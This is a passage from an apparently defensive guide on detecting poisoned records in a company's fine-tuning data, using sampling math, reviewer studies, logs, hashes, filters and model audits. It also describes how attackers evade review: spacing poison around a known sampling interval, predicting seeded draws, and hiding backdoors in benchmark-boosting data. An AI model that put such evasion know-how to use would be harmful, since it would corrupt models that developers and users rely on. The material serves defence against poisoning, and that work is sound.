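These calculations are valid only if the sample is random. Many reviewers would instead open the file and read the first hundred rows. If the company stores its records in order of arrival, those rows are the oldest and the contractor's latest batch is near the end, so the reviewer has no chance of drawing a poisoned record from that batch.

Auditors call this method block selection. ACCA's *Audit sampling*, a guide from an international accountancy body, lists it among five methods from the international auditing standard. Another is haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without any system, which for a dataset might mean scrolling down and stopping here and there. eCampusOntario's *Planning an IS Audit* describes it as a matter of discretion or convenience. A reviewer who picks this way may avoid long answers without noticing. The PCAOB accepts haphazard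 selection for some audit tests, but a reviewer can't calculate the chance of drawing a poisoned record this way, because each record's chance of selection is unknown.

NIST's *Appendix B. Random Number Tables* (2026), written for inspectors of packaged goods, describes a simple way to draw a random sample without a computer. The inspector numbers every package, then picks packages using random numbers from a printed table, starting where a pencil lands when dropped with eyes closed. Every package must have the same chance of being picked, regardless of its contents or its place in the warehouse.

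To sample the company's records, the reviewer would read the table in groups of five digits. The first column of the first table begins 11164, 21215, 10438, 36792, 73944. The reviewer would take the records matching the first four numbers and skip 73944, because the dataset has only 50,000 records. A computer can draw all 200 numbers in a moment.

**Predictable draws.** A computer usually produces random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the reviewer always uses the date as the seed, an engineer who knows this can run the program in advance, see which 200 records it will pick and poison others. The chance of drawing a poisoned record is then again zero, even though the numbers look random.

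*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how customers can check the work of a cloud company that fine-tunes a model for them. The customer recomputes randomly chosen parts of the training. The company must commit to its results, using hashes, before it can learn which parts the customer will check. If the customer starts checking while training is still running, the pattern of early checks may reveal which parts will be checked next.

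For training data, the equivalent is to freeze the dataset before choosing the seed. Once the engineer has frozen the copy, the approver could roll a die ten times and write the ten digits next to the hash on the signed page. Nobody could have known the digits while the data could still be changed. A colleague can later enter the same digits and confirm that the reviewer read the right 200 records. ISO's *Random sampling and randomization procedures* (2009) covers both dice and computer programs, and is meant to make draws traceable and reproducible where a contract or the law requires it.

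A reviewer could also pick a random starting point and then read every 250th record, which gives a sample of 200. The PCAOB counts this as a random-based method. If the fifty poisoned answers are next to one another, this method has a 20% chance of including one, slightly better than a simple random sample. But if an editor who knows the interval places the fifty answers exactly 250 records apart, the sample contains either all of them or none, and the chance of drawing any falls to one in 250.

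Large datasets often come in many files, and the reviewer should draw from one numbered list that covers them all, because the poisoned records may be concentrated in a single file. Suppose the company keeps its records in 100 files of 500, and all fifty poisoned answers are in one of them. A reviewer who draws 200 records from the full list has an 18% chance of drawing a poisoned answer. If the reviewer instead picks four files at random and reads fifty records in each, the chance falls to about 4%. The reviewer will almost certainly draw a poisoned answer if the poisoned file is among the four, but the chance of picking that file is only 4%.

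### Dividing the sample by source

Sources don't all deserve the same trust, and the reviewer can take account of this by dividing the frame into strata, or groups, and drawing a random sample from each. Suppose the contractor has written 6,000 of the company's 50,000 records over the years. The reviewer can divide the 200 readings in proportion to the size of each group, or spend half of them on the contractor:

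| Division of the 200 readings | From the contractor's 6,000 | From the other 44,000 | Draw probability if the contractor's records hold all fifty | Draw probability if the others hold all fifty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 24 | 176 | 18% | 18% |
| Half and half | 100 | 100 | 57% | 11% |

Dividing the sample in proportion gives almost exactly the same chance of drawing a poisoned record as a simple random sample. The benefit comes entirely from reading more of the records that the company trusts less, which lowers the chance of drawing a poisoned record from the rest. Drawing more heavily from recently changed records works the same way.

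The company shouldn't tell its editors how it divides the sample. A support agent who learned that half of the readings went to the contractor could plant poison in the staff's own answers, where the chance of drawing it is 11%. Jin and colleagues likewise let customers concentrate their checks on the parts that worry them most, provided the cloud company can't find out which parts those are. They suggest changing the strategy often enough that past checks can't be used to predict future ones.

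Some groups of records are so important that the reviewer should read all of them instead of a sample. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk. If forty of the company's answers are about what customers should do with a swollen battery, the reviewer can read all forty in under an hour, then draw the 200 random records from the rest.

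### Fixing the decision rule in advance

Before anyone draws the sample, the company should write down how it will respond to the result. Otherwise a manager facing a launch deadline may decide that one odd answer is probably a mistake, delete it and start the training run.

The electronics company could require its reviewer to read 200 records drawn from the frozen copy. If any answer favoured an outside business and nobody could explain why, the run wouldn't start, and the reviewer would then read everything else from the same source.

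Finding one poisoned record is a reason to look for more, rather than just remove it, because it probably isn't the only one. In a sample of 200 out of 50,000, each record represents 250, so one poisoned answer suggests a few hundred in the whole dataset. That estimate is very unreliable; in the company's case the true number is fifty. The PCAOB similarly notes that discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a wider investigation than discovering an error.

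The rule should also state k, the number of poisoned records assumed when choosing the sample size. A manager who knows that reading 200 records gives an 18% chance of drawing one of fifty poisoned records can decide whether that chance is acceptable. The sample size alone may sound careful, but it isn't enough to make that decision.

### Acceptance sampling in factories

Sampling to decide whether to accept a delivery is much older than AI. In acceptance sampling, a factory's customer inspects part of a shipment and accepts the whole shipment if the number of defects is no higher than an agreed limit. In the 1930s, Dodge and Romig developed the best-known early tables for this, which Aslam and colleagues mention.

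The method allows some defects because a buyer of a million screws can accept a few thousand bad ones and would pay far more for a perfect delivery. For the company's dataset, such a plan might allow up to two bad records in a sample of 200. With fifty poisoned records, the dataset would pass 99.9% of the time. It would pass even if the reviewer had found one of the repair-shop answers and counted it as a defect.

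The factory method also relies on defects occurring independently of the inspection. The position of a worn machine's bad screws in the crate doesn't depend on where the inspector usually takes samples, but a contractor's employee who has noticed that the customer reads only the first hundred rows can put poisoned records after them.

Past results are also less useful against an attacker. A machine that has produced good screws for a year will probably produce good ones tomorrow, so it makes sense to inspect fewer of them. But an attacker can deliver clean batches for a year so that later batches are inspected less.

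### Discovery sampling in audits

Auditors have a method closer to what the company needs. *Statistical Sampling*, a manual from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes discovery sampling as a way to find things that should hardly ever occur, such as fraud. The auditor chooses a rate of fraud that would be intolerable and the desired probability of finding at least one case if the rate is that high, then looks up the sample size in a table.

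In the manual's example, auditors need to check 225 of 500 items to be 95% sure of finding an error if five of the items (1%) are wrong. The formula by Aslam and colleagues gives the same number.

Finding an error in the sample doesn't prove that the error rate is intolerable, although GAO also says auditors would then know it is "at least as great as the specified intolerable rate". If only one of the 500 items were wrong, a sample of 225 would still have a 45% chance of including it. Aslam and colleagues correctly note that an election audit will quite often find a bad precinct even when there are too few to change the outcome. GAO's mistake doesn't matter for the company, because one deliberately planted answer is reason enough to stop.

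Auditors designed discovery sampling to look for fraud, but they don't usually expect to find any. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* describes them as having an "innocent until proven guilty" attitude to the inventory they inspect. Audit guidance from HUD, the US housing department, is similarly relaxed. It suggests checking at least 20 items when there are between 100 and 199, and if none fails, the auditor has a "high degree of confidence" that performance is at an acceptable level. But if 26 of 199 items were bad, a random sample of 20 would still come out clean about one time in twenty. That may be fine for paperwork, but for training data it would mean accepting that 13% of the records could be poisoned.

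When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned records, a larger dataset requires a larger sample to have the same chance of finding one. The assumption that fails most clearly here is that only the rate of poisoned records matters. The PCAOB says the number of items in a population has "virtually no effect on sample size" unless the population is very small, but this applies when the poisoned records are a fixed share of the dataset.

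An attacker also has good reason to keep the number of poisoned records low. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a customer who checks only 1% of 1,000 blocks of computation has a 65% chance of catching a dishonest cloud company that tampered with 100 of them. If the company needed to tamper with only one block, the chance would be 1%. The researchers say that an attacker does best by concentrating the damage in as few blocks as possible.

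They argue that the risk of being caught still deters cloud companies, because a single discovery would destroy their customers' trust. That risk could also deter a support agent who would lose their job. It is less likely to deter a freelance writer whom the contractor hired for one delivery, or someone posing as a customer under a false name.

Election auditors assume an attacker from the start, and unlike the company, they can calculate how much fraud it would take to change the result. Suppose a candidate wins by 1% in a county with 400 precincts of equal size, and nobody would dare to change more than a fifth of the votes in any one precinct. A cheat would have to corrupt at least ten precincts to change the result, so the auditors set k at 10 and check 103 precincts for 95% confidence.

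Training data has no equivalent of an election's margin of victory, and the company doesn't know which behaviour an attacker wants. It therefore has to choose k, the number of poisoned records to plan for, by judgement. If it chooses too high a number, its sample will be too small. For example, if it plans for fifty poisoned records and reads 2,900 records, but the attacker needed only ten, its chance of drawing at least one poisoned record is 45% instead of 95%.

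## Recognising a poisoned record on reading it

The 18% chance holds only if the reviewer recognises every poisoned record they read. One of the repair-shop answers might turn up in the sample but seem so polite and helpful that the reviewer passes it. The company would then train on all fifty, just as if the sample had missed them.

### Recognition rate and false alarm rate

The recognition rate is the share of poisoned records that a reviewer flags when reading them. The false alarm rate is the share of clean records that the reviewer flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who flags every record has a perfect recognition rate.

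To find a particular poisoned record, the reviewer has to draw it, which has a chance of n/N, and then recognise it. If s is the recognition rate, the chance of both is s × n/N. Putting this in place of n/N in the approximation for random sampling gives

chance of finding poison ≈ 1 − (1 − s n/N)^k

For the company's fifty records among 50,000, the results are:

| Recognition rate | Chance of finding at least one with 200 read | Records to read for a 95% chance |
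|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 2,900 |
| 90% | 16.5% | 3,200 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 5,800 |
| 14% | 2.8% | 20,800 |

A reviewer who recognises only half of the poisoned records has to read twice as many records for the same chance of finding one. A clean sample also rules out less. The rule of three becomes 3/(s × n), where s is the recognition rate and n is the sample size. At a recognition rate of 14%, a clean sample of 200 only rules out a poisoned share of about 11% or more, which is over 5,000 records.

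The formula assumes that a reviewer has an independent chance of recognising each poisoned record, which overstates the chance of detection when the records resemble one another. A reviewer who sees nothing odd in one repair-shop answer will probably see nothing odd in the next. Suppose a recognition rate of 14% means that one reviewer in seven knows the shop has no connection with the company and flags every such answer, while the other six flag none. This makes little difference in a sample of 200, where the chance of finding poison is 2.5% instead of 2.8%. But if the reviewer reads all 50,000 records, the true chance is 14%, while the formula gives more than 99.9%.

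The reviewer almost always has to recognise the poison from a single example, because a random sample of 200 has less than a 2% chance of containing two or more of the fifty poisoned answers. Repetition could otherwise help, since someone who reads the same shop's name for the third time may become suspicious.

### What professional labellers caught

Zeng and colleagues tested how well 48 people from three data-labelling companies could recognise poisoned pictures. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 pictures each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of things such as cats and trucks. They poisoned 10% of each dataset, using a different attack for each but the same 100 positions, so that they could compare the results. Three labellers inspected each dataset, and nobody inspected more than one. The labellers saw each picture with its label and judged whether the picture was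 clean and matched the label.

| What the attack altered | Number of attacks | Poisoned records the labellers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 92% |
| Label and image | 10 | 89% |
| Image only | 5 | Less than 14% |

The labellers also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures.

The attacks that altered only the image produced clean-label poison. The labellers missed over 86% of it, which is little better than the 90% that someone flagging a tenth of the pictures at random would have missed.

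Zeng and colleagues question the "traditional wisdom" that human supervision is the final backstop against poisoning. Their results support this objection for altered images. People did well at spotting altered labels, and better than the automated methods in the same study, but still missed about one in ten.

These rates don't transfer easily to other data. The 92% comes from one attack, three labellers and a single collection of pictures, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that image resolution and subject could affect the result. One picture in ten was poisoned, a hundred times the share in the electronics company's dataset, so the labellers had many poisoned pictures to find.

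The company's records also take more knowledge to check than labelled images do. Anyone can see that a picture of a cat labelled "truck" is wrong, but a reader can see that an answer shouldn't recommend a certain repair shop only if they know which shops the company works with. A support manager might recognise nearly all fifty answers, and a temporary employee hardly any.

### Poisoned text

There are fewer human studies of text. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025), seven students tried to pick out the poisoned texts among 400 film reviews. Half of the reviews were poisoned, with twenty examples from each of ten attacks. The students missed between 22% and 94% of the poisoned reviews, depending on the attack.

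The attack with the 94% miss rate barely worked on the model it was supposed to corrupt. The other nine attacks succeeded at least 72% of the time, and readers missed between 22% and 76% of the reviews those attacks poisoned. The recognition rate therefore ranged from 24% to 78%, which is too wide for a company to pick one figure for the formula.

The conditions also favoured the readers. Before the test they had labelled and compared similar texts and worked through examples with explanations. Every page they saw contained ten poisoned reviews and ten clean ones. A reviewer at the electronics company has no examples of the poison and may never have seen any.

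Film reviews are also a poor match for the repair-shop answers because the poisoned reviews were recognisable mostly by their wording. An answer that steers a customer towards a shop is closer to a phishing email, which can be well written and still mislead. In the phishing study *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, people who knew they had to tell phishing from genuine emails judged about three in four of each kind correctly. They chose to look for more information about only 8% of the phishing emails and 7% of the genuine ones. This low rate matters for the company because its reviewer could settle the question of the repair shop by checking a list of approved partners.

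*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a test in which two medical PhD candidates looked for altered texts among 200. They couldn't reliably pick them out, even when there were twenty. Two readers are too few to give a dependable detection rate.

### Why people miss rare targets

In all these tests, readers could expect to find something. The company's reviewer will probably read 200 records without seeing a poisoned one, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

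Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for one item among others, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when a target appears in at most a tenth of searches. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

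Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell targets from other items didn't change significantly, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting one, so they more often decided that nothing was there. As far as the data could show, the effect was no smaller in radiologists and airport screeners than in novices.

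Targets are rarer in the company's situation than in most of these experiments, where they usually appeared in 2% to 5% of searches and few studies went below 1%. The true effect may also be smaller than the average, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which may mean that unremarkable results went unpublished.

The shift was larger when people were told after every search whether they had been right, which a dataset reviewer almost never learns. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories one at a time without feedback. As one category became rare, they began to count more things as belonging to it. Reading records one by one resembles this task at least as much as it resembles searching an X-ray. So after two hours without a find, the company's reviewer could become too lenient or start flagging answers that are merely clumsy.

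Mind wandering may be a simpler explanation for many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people each search 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on half of the screens for some participants and on a tenth for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. Among the 60 people whose data the researchers kept, mind wandering explained most of the effect of rarity in most of the analyses.

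This finding depends on people noticing that their attention had drifted and reporting it honestly. If it is right, reading 200 support answers in one sitting of more than three hours is a bad idea. The company could spread them over a week at forty a day. Dewis and colleagues didn't test whether shorter sessions help, but the change wouldn't add any work.

### Sabotage or an ordinary mistake

Reviewers also flag clean records. Zeng and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 9.13%, at which a reviewer who reads 200 records wrongly flags about 18. The same sample contains 0.2 poisoned records on average, so even if the reviewer recognised 90% of poisoned records, only about one flagged record in a hundred would be poisoned.

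If the company spends ten minutes on each flag, 18 flags take three hours, nearly as long as reading the sample. A sample of 2,900 would produce about 265 flags. The rate for support answers may be quite different, since the labellers were judging very small pictures. But a company that plans only for the reading time will be short of staff.

Many of the flagged records will contain a real mistake that nobody planted. In a study by You and Lowd, readers judged whether some unaltered film reviews were positive or negative, and their majority verdict matched the official label in 92.9% of cases. They judged at most twenty such reviews, so the figure probably reflects one disagreement in fourteen. That sample is too small to give an error rate, but it illustrates how a label can look wrong in data that no attacker has touched.

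Suppose 3% of the company's answers contain ordinary mistakes. That makes 1,500 records, or thirty for every poisoned one. The reviewer might find an answer that gives customers 14 days to return a product instead of 30. The text would be the same whether the writer mistyped the number, nobody updated it when the policy changed, or somebody wanted to discourage returns.

The reviewer therefore has to look beyond the record, starting with its entry in the log. The reviewer can then read other answers by the same writer and search the whole dataset for the same claim or name. Ordinary mistakes tend to be scattered, with different people making different errors and no one obviously benefiting. Fifty answers that recommend the same repair shop don't fit that pattern, and a reviewer who suspects one of them can find the rest in seconds by searching for the shop's name.

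The search works less well if the attacker imitates a common mistake, such as quoting the old returns period. The company can correct the answer without knowing why it was wrong, but it should also record the answer's source. If one contractor accounts for 12% of the dataset but 60% of the mistakes, the pattern is worth investigating even if each mistake looks accidental.

The decision rule also has to allow for false alarms. If every flag stopped the training run, the company would never train a model, and the reviewer would soon flag fewer records. A better rule would stop the run only when a flag remains unexplained, and would assign someone other than the reviewer to decide whether an explanation is good enough.

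### When no single record shows anything

The recognition rate is zero for some poison, because the effect comes from a pattern across the dataset that isn't visible in any single record. Suppose the contractor's writers answer hundreds of questions about chargers and, whenever two brands would do equally well, mention the same one first. Every answer is correct and helpful, so a reviewer who judges them one at a time has no reason to flag any.

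With s = 0, the formula gives a chance of zero for every sample size, even if the sample is all 50,000 records. In the charger example, someone who counted brand names would notice the imbalance, but other patterns could lie in features that nobody would think to count.

The attack in *Phantom Transfer* is of this general kind, and it depends on what share of the dataset is poisoned. If similar attacks do too, a contractor who supplies 600 of the company's records poses less risk of such an attack than one who supplies most of them. The company would then get more protection from limiting how much data comes from any one source than from reading more of the records.

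### Improving recognition

A written checklist is the cheapest improvement. It gives every reviewer the same questions, including those who don't know the business well. For support answers it might ask:

- Does the answer name an outside business, product, person or website, and is that name on the list of approved partners?
- Does the customer's question call for this information?
- Do the figures and conditions match the current policy?
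- Who would benefit if many answers said the same thing?

With the first question in front of them, even a temporary employee could catch a repair-shop answer, because they would only need to notice a name and look it up, even if the answer didn't seem suspicious. But a checklist covers only the attacks its writer thought of, and reviewers may pay less attention to everything else. A reviewer checking for outside businesses could pass an answer that leaves out a safety warning. The company should also keep the checklist away from the people who write the answers.

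Showing the old and new versions of a record side by side gives the reviewer less to judge. If an intruder has overwritten an old answer about cracked screens, a reviewer who sees only the new answer has to judge four or five sentences that all sound reasonable. A reviewer who sees both versions can tell that only the shop's name has changed, and can ask why anyone changed it. A comparison can help even when the change can't be seen by eye. If it shows that somebody altered the pixels of a photograph that nobody had a reason to edit, the alteration is suspicious whatever the picture looks like.

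The method does not help with new records, because they have no earlier version. In the running example, the contractor delivered the fifty answers as new records, so the reviewer would have to rely on the checklist.

Two people who read the same records independently should miss fewer poisoned ones than a single reader would. If each recognises half of the poisoned records and their misses are unrelated, together they recognise 75%. They must not see each other's verdicts, and the company has to follow up every record that either of them flags. If it followed up only the records that both flagged, the recognition rate would fall to 25%.

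A second reader is usually more useful reading different records. If each reader recognises half of the poisoned records they see, two people who read the same 200 records have a 14% chance of finding at least one of the fifty poisoned records. If they read 200 different records each, the chance is 18%. Reading the same records twice is worthwhile mainly for a small group that the company wants to check completely, such as the forty answers about swollen batteries.

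Adding readers also helps only if they have different blind spots. Two people who don't know about the repair shop will both pass the answer, and no number of readers will see an invisible change. Research on rare targets offers no clear support for adding readers either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity and another in which this made no difference. It also lists measures that didn't remove the effect, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at.

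One instruction that did work asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was there. Becker and colleagues point out that this would be hopeless at an airport, because every bag would produce a suspect item. It may suit a dataset better, because investigating a record doesn't hold up a queue of people. The reviewer could pick the most suspicious answer in each batch of twenty, which gives ten to investigate from a sample of 200. The investigation still has to be thorough, because the effect of rarity returned in a later experiment when people then decided whether the item they had picked was really a target.

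Planting known test records is the only one of these measures that also lets the company measure its recognition rate. Airports in many countries do something similar, using software that inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, notifies screeners immediately when they spot one, and records their results. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take extra training.

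Becker and colleagues tested whether planting known targets also helps people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students each searched 250 screens for a letter that appeared on a tenth of them. When the researchers added fifty screens with known targets and feedback, the students missed fewer of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets also reduced misses but raised false alarms.

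Planted targets seem to work by making targets feel less rare, but they have to resemble the real ones. When people searched for two different letters, they improved most on the one planted more often. Test records about repair shops therefore won't do much to help a reviewer notice a missing battery warning. The company should plant several kinds of test record, and someone other than the reviewer should write them.

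Suppose the approver mixes twenty test records into the 200, and the reviewer finds 18. The measured recognition rate is 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If the reviewer finds 90 out of 100 over five reviews, the range narrows to 82% to 95%. The rate applies only to poison like the test records, so the company should measure it separately for each kind. If the reviewer finds only 12 of the twenty, the recognition rate is about 60%, and the chance of finding one of the fifty repair-shop answers in a sample of 200 drops from 18% to 11%.

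The approver should add the test records only to the copy that the reviewer reads. If they got into the frozen dataset, the company would be poisoning its own model, though the hash check before training would detect the change.

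## The three controls together: what they stop and what gets through

A reviewer who picks 200 records at random from the whole dataset has an 18% chance of drawing at least one of the fifty repair-shop answers. If the reviewer picks the 200 only from the 2,000 records that have changed since the last approval, the chance is 99.5%. But this improvement depends on both the access list and the log working.

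### Letting the log choose the records

Putting the 2,000 changed records into the formula for random sampling gives

1 − (1 − 200/2,000)^50 ≈ 99.5%

The reviewer still has to recognise the poison. Professional labellers recognised roughly 14% of subtly altered pictures. At that rate, the chance of finding at least one poisoned record is 51%. The chance was under 3% with 200 records sampled from the whole dataset.

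For the repair-shop answers, 51% may be too high because the answers resemble one another. If one reviewer in seven would flag all of them and the other six would flag none, the chance that a reviewer flags any is 14%, however many they read. But a sample from the changes contains five poisoned answers on average, and at least two about 97% of the time, so a reviewer who doesn't question the shop's name at first may do so by the fourth answer. The company can test this by planting several similar test records in one review and counting how many the reviewer flags.

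The log also shows where each change came from, so the reviewer can narrow down which records to read. The contractor delivered 600 of the 2,000 changed records. A random sample of 200 of those 600 has a 98% chance of including a poisoned record even if there are only ten, and reading all 600 takes ten hours. But checking only the contractor's records leaves the 1,100 corrections and 300 imported chats unread, which makes sense only if the company trusts its own staff and customers much more than the contractor.

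The access list has to protect the old hash list as well as the data, because an editor who can rewrite the old hashes can keep an altered record out of the set the reviewer samples from.

### Where the combination fails

In each of these cases the reviewer reads 200 records chosen from the changes in the log:

| Where the poison is | Chance of drawing any | Chance of finding any at 14% recognition |
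|---|---|---|
| 50 poisoned records, all in the log | 99.5% | 51% |
| 10 poisoned records, all in the log | 65% | 13% |
| 50 poisoned records, half of them missing from the log | 93% | 30% |
| 50 poisoned records, all missing from the log | 0% | 0% |
| 50 poisoned records, all in the version approved earlier | 0% | 0% |

Missing entries do this much damage only if the company relies on the log alone and doesn't compare hash lists.

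Comparing hash lists doesn't detect poison that was already in the approved version, either because an earlier review missed it or because the company adopted a whole dataset that contained it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built poisoned training data that also raised a model's score on a public benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare models. Scores rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the backdoors worked in 82% to 100% of tests. A team that approves new data because it improves scores would have approved this data. However, the researchers ran each combination only once and didn't test whether real developers would adopt the data.

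Once old poison is in the approved version, reading only the changes will never reveal it. Random samples from the whole dataset at least had an 18% chance each time. The company can divide the reading between the two:

| Division of the 200 readings | Chance if the fifty are among the 2,000 changes | Chance if they are among the 48,000 older records |
|---|---|---|
| All from the changes | 99.5% | 0% |
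| 150 from the changes, 50 from the rest | 98% | 5% |
| 100 from each | 92% | 10% |

Moving fifty readings to the older records does little harm but also little good. It is better to read about 2,800 of the older records a single time, which takes 47 hours and gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of fifty bad records. The reviewer can then concentrate on changes with more confidence.

Reading all 2,000 changes takes 33 hours. If fifty records are poisoned, this is barely more likely than the sample to include one. If ten are poisoned, the chance of including at least one rises from 65% to 100%. The chance of finding one rises from 13% to 78%, if the reviewer has a 14% chance of recognising each poisoned record and judges each independently. The company also has to allow time for false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly flags 9% of clean records, as the labellers did, investigating the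 roughly 180 flags at ten minutes each adds another 30 hours. The whole job then takes one person about a week and a half, compared with less than a day for the sample.

### Four attackers against three controls

The table assumes that software enforces the access list, someone compares the hash lists before each run, and the reviewer reads 200 of the changes. The tracing column covers poison that reaches the model but that the company can trace to its source once somebody notices the harm. The last column covers poison that the company may never notice.

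| Attacker | Prevented | Likely found before training | Traceable only afterwards | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider with write access | Approving their own edits; changing files their job doesn't require | Edits missing from the log | Logged edits with a believable reason, back to one person | Correct answers that together favour something |
| Intruder using an insider's account | Logging in with a stolen password alone | Edits missing from the log, or ones the account's owner denies making | Logged edits, back to the account but not the intruder | A few edits that look like the owner's usual work |
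| Supplier or labelling contractor | Changing the master file after delivery | Records outside the order; obvious promotion | Believable records, back to the delivery and perhaps the writer | Patterns spread over many deliveries |
| Outsider whose content is collected | Editing the files directly | Crude abuse in imported chats | Content saved with its web address or chat number | Believable content, especially from the web |

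The controls work best against an intruder, who has to get past the login, stay within one account's permissions and either log the changes or leave them unexplained. They do much less against a supplier, because the only check on a poisoned batch before it reaches the model is the person who reads samples of the data.

Limiting how much of a record an outsider can write also seems to help. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studied attackers who contribute training data so that the finished model will reveal other contributors' questions. The poisoned training set had 100 of the attacker's records and 5,040 clean ones. In one test on a 14-billion-parameter model, the attacker recovered 2.4% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word without poisoning, 8.4% by submitting whole records, and 3.5% when limited to sending prompts to a chatbot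 that wrote the replies.

Submitting whole records was more effective in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The electronics company's customers are in the weaker position because they write only their own side of each chat. They can still do some harm, in this case to other customers.

### Tracing the poison and retraining

Suppose the review misses the fifty answers and the company releases the model. Two months later a customer complains that the chatbot sent her to an expensive repair shop. The log and the saved versions determine whether the company needs a day or several weeks to fix the problem.

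1. An engineer searches the frozen copy used for that training run for the shop's name and finds fifty records in seconds.
2. The log shows that all fifty arrived in one delivery, and the attached list shows who wrote each answer.
3. The engineer pulls out everything else by the same writer, including records from earlier deliveries, and the support manager reads it.
4. The frozen copies of other versions show which other models learned from the same records.
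5. The company removes the poisoned records, reviews the new version and trains again.

The new run should start from the original model that the company bought or downloaded, because further training of the poisoned model may leave some of the behaviour in place. Retraining is practical for a dataset of this size. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues needed about half an hour on one high-end graphics processor to fine-tune a model on roughly 1,000 records with LoRA. At the same rate, 50,000 records would take about 25 hours.

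Without the frozen copy, the engineer would have to search a working file that staff have been editing for two months. Somebody may already have corrected some of the answers, and nobody could be certain what data the released model was trained on.

A text search works only if the poisoned records contain distinctive text to search for. If the only sign is that the model seems to favor one charger brand too much, the company can train a second model without the contractor's records and see whether the preference disappears. That test takes another day of computing and requires a log that gives the source of every record.

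Retraining a large language model from scratch costs far more than repeating a fine-tuning run, so its developer may prefer unlearning, which means removing the effect of the bad records from the finished model. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) adjusted poisoned summarisation models to make them worse at reproducing the suspect examples. This restored an average of 85% of the original behaviour, at a sixth to a quarter of the cost of full retraining. When the attacker had prepared for the defence, it restored 78% to 82%.

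*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", cites less encouraging tests, in which the methods were given the exact set of poisoned records and still often failed to remove the behaviour. A company that can retrain in a day has little reason to risk unlearning instead.

### Whether automated screening closes the gap

Software can examine all 50,000 records, which no reviewer has time to do, so it could in principle find poison in the older ones. Some methods do this far better than others.

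Furukawa and Oprea tried to find the 100 poisoned records they had added to the 5,040 clean ones. They tested three anomaly detectors, applying each to the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. They also had a language model judge every record on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy. The best of these ten set-ups, a detector called CVDD applied to the answers, flagged 39% of the poisoned records, and 37% of the records it flagged were poisoned. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.378. Five of the ten found none of the poisoned records. The language model flagged 4% of them, and fewer than 2% of its flags were correct, no better than flagging records at random.

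The researchers conclude that filtering is largely ineffective, which is true for removing poison. Even Furukawa and Oprea's best method missed most of the poisoned records. But the electronics company needs to find only one to know that something is wrong. If CVDD performed equally well on its data, it would flag about 660 of the 50,000 records, which a person could read in 11 hours. Around 19 of them, or one in 34, would be poisoned. That is a slightly higher share than among the changed records, and the flagged records would include older ones.

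The company can't count on that result. The same detector flagged 14% of the poisoned records when the researchers ran it on questions and answers together, and none when they ran it on questions alone. Nobody could have picked the right set-up without knowing where the poison was.

Some filters select for the wrong property. Wu and colleagues tested one that flags text with high perplexity. Set to flag at most 5% of clean records, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned records in one dataset and none in two others. The poisoned text was typically easier to predict than the clean text. A second filter, based on how poorly a partly trained model predicted each answer, ranked almost every poisoned record as less suspicious than the clean ones. The researchers acknowledge that flagging low scores instead might work better, but a defender would have to know in advance which end to flag.

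*Phantom Transfer* reports that none of eleven data-level defences consistently stopped its attack, even when the defenders had a full description of it. In most of those tests every record was poisoned, so the result is only weak evidence about an attack that hides fifty poisoned records among 50,000 clean ones.

Thota and Nilizadeh had more success by training a model on the suspect data and estimating how much each record influenced its behaviour on 1,000 clean documents. They then checked the most influential records for problems such as toxic language or facts that contradicted the source. Between 85% and 92% of the records they flagged were poisoned.

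That figure is the share of flags that were correct, not the share of poison found. Thota and Nilizadeh also needed access to the model's internal calculations, which a company that fine-tunes through an online service may not have. Poison made up at least 2.5% of their data, compared with 0.1% at the electronics company. The tests by Furukawa and Oprea and by Wu and colleagues also used datasets with about 2% poison or more, so none of these results shows how well the methods work at 0.1%.

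### Auditing the finished model

A team can also test the model after training and before release. This is too late to save the cost of the training run, but the team can examine the model's behaviour without having to recognise the records that caused it.

Localize-and-Detect, a method that Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, compares the fine-tuned model with the original in two stages. The auditor first searches a list of tasks (141 in the study) for the three on which the two models' predictions differ most, then collects 90 answers from each model on each of those tasks. If a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's, the auditor reports poisoning.

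The researchers tested it on their 108 poisoned models and on 30 clean ones:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Poisoned models for which the audit named the right task | 56 of 108 |
| The same, counting only attacks that worked at least 60% of the time | 45 of 53 |
| Clean models wrongly reported as poisoned | 1 of 30 |
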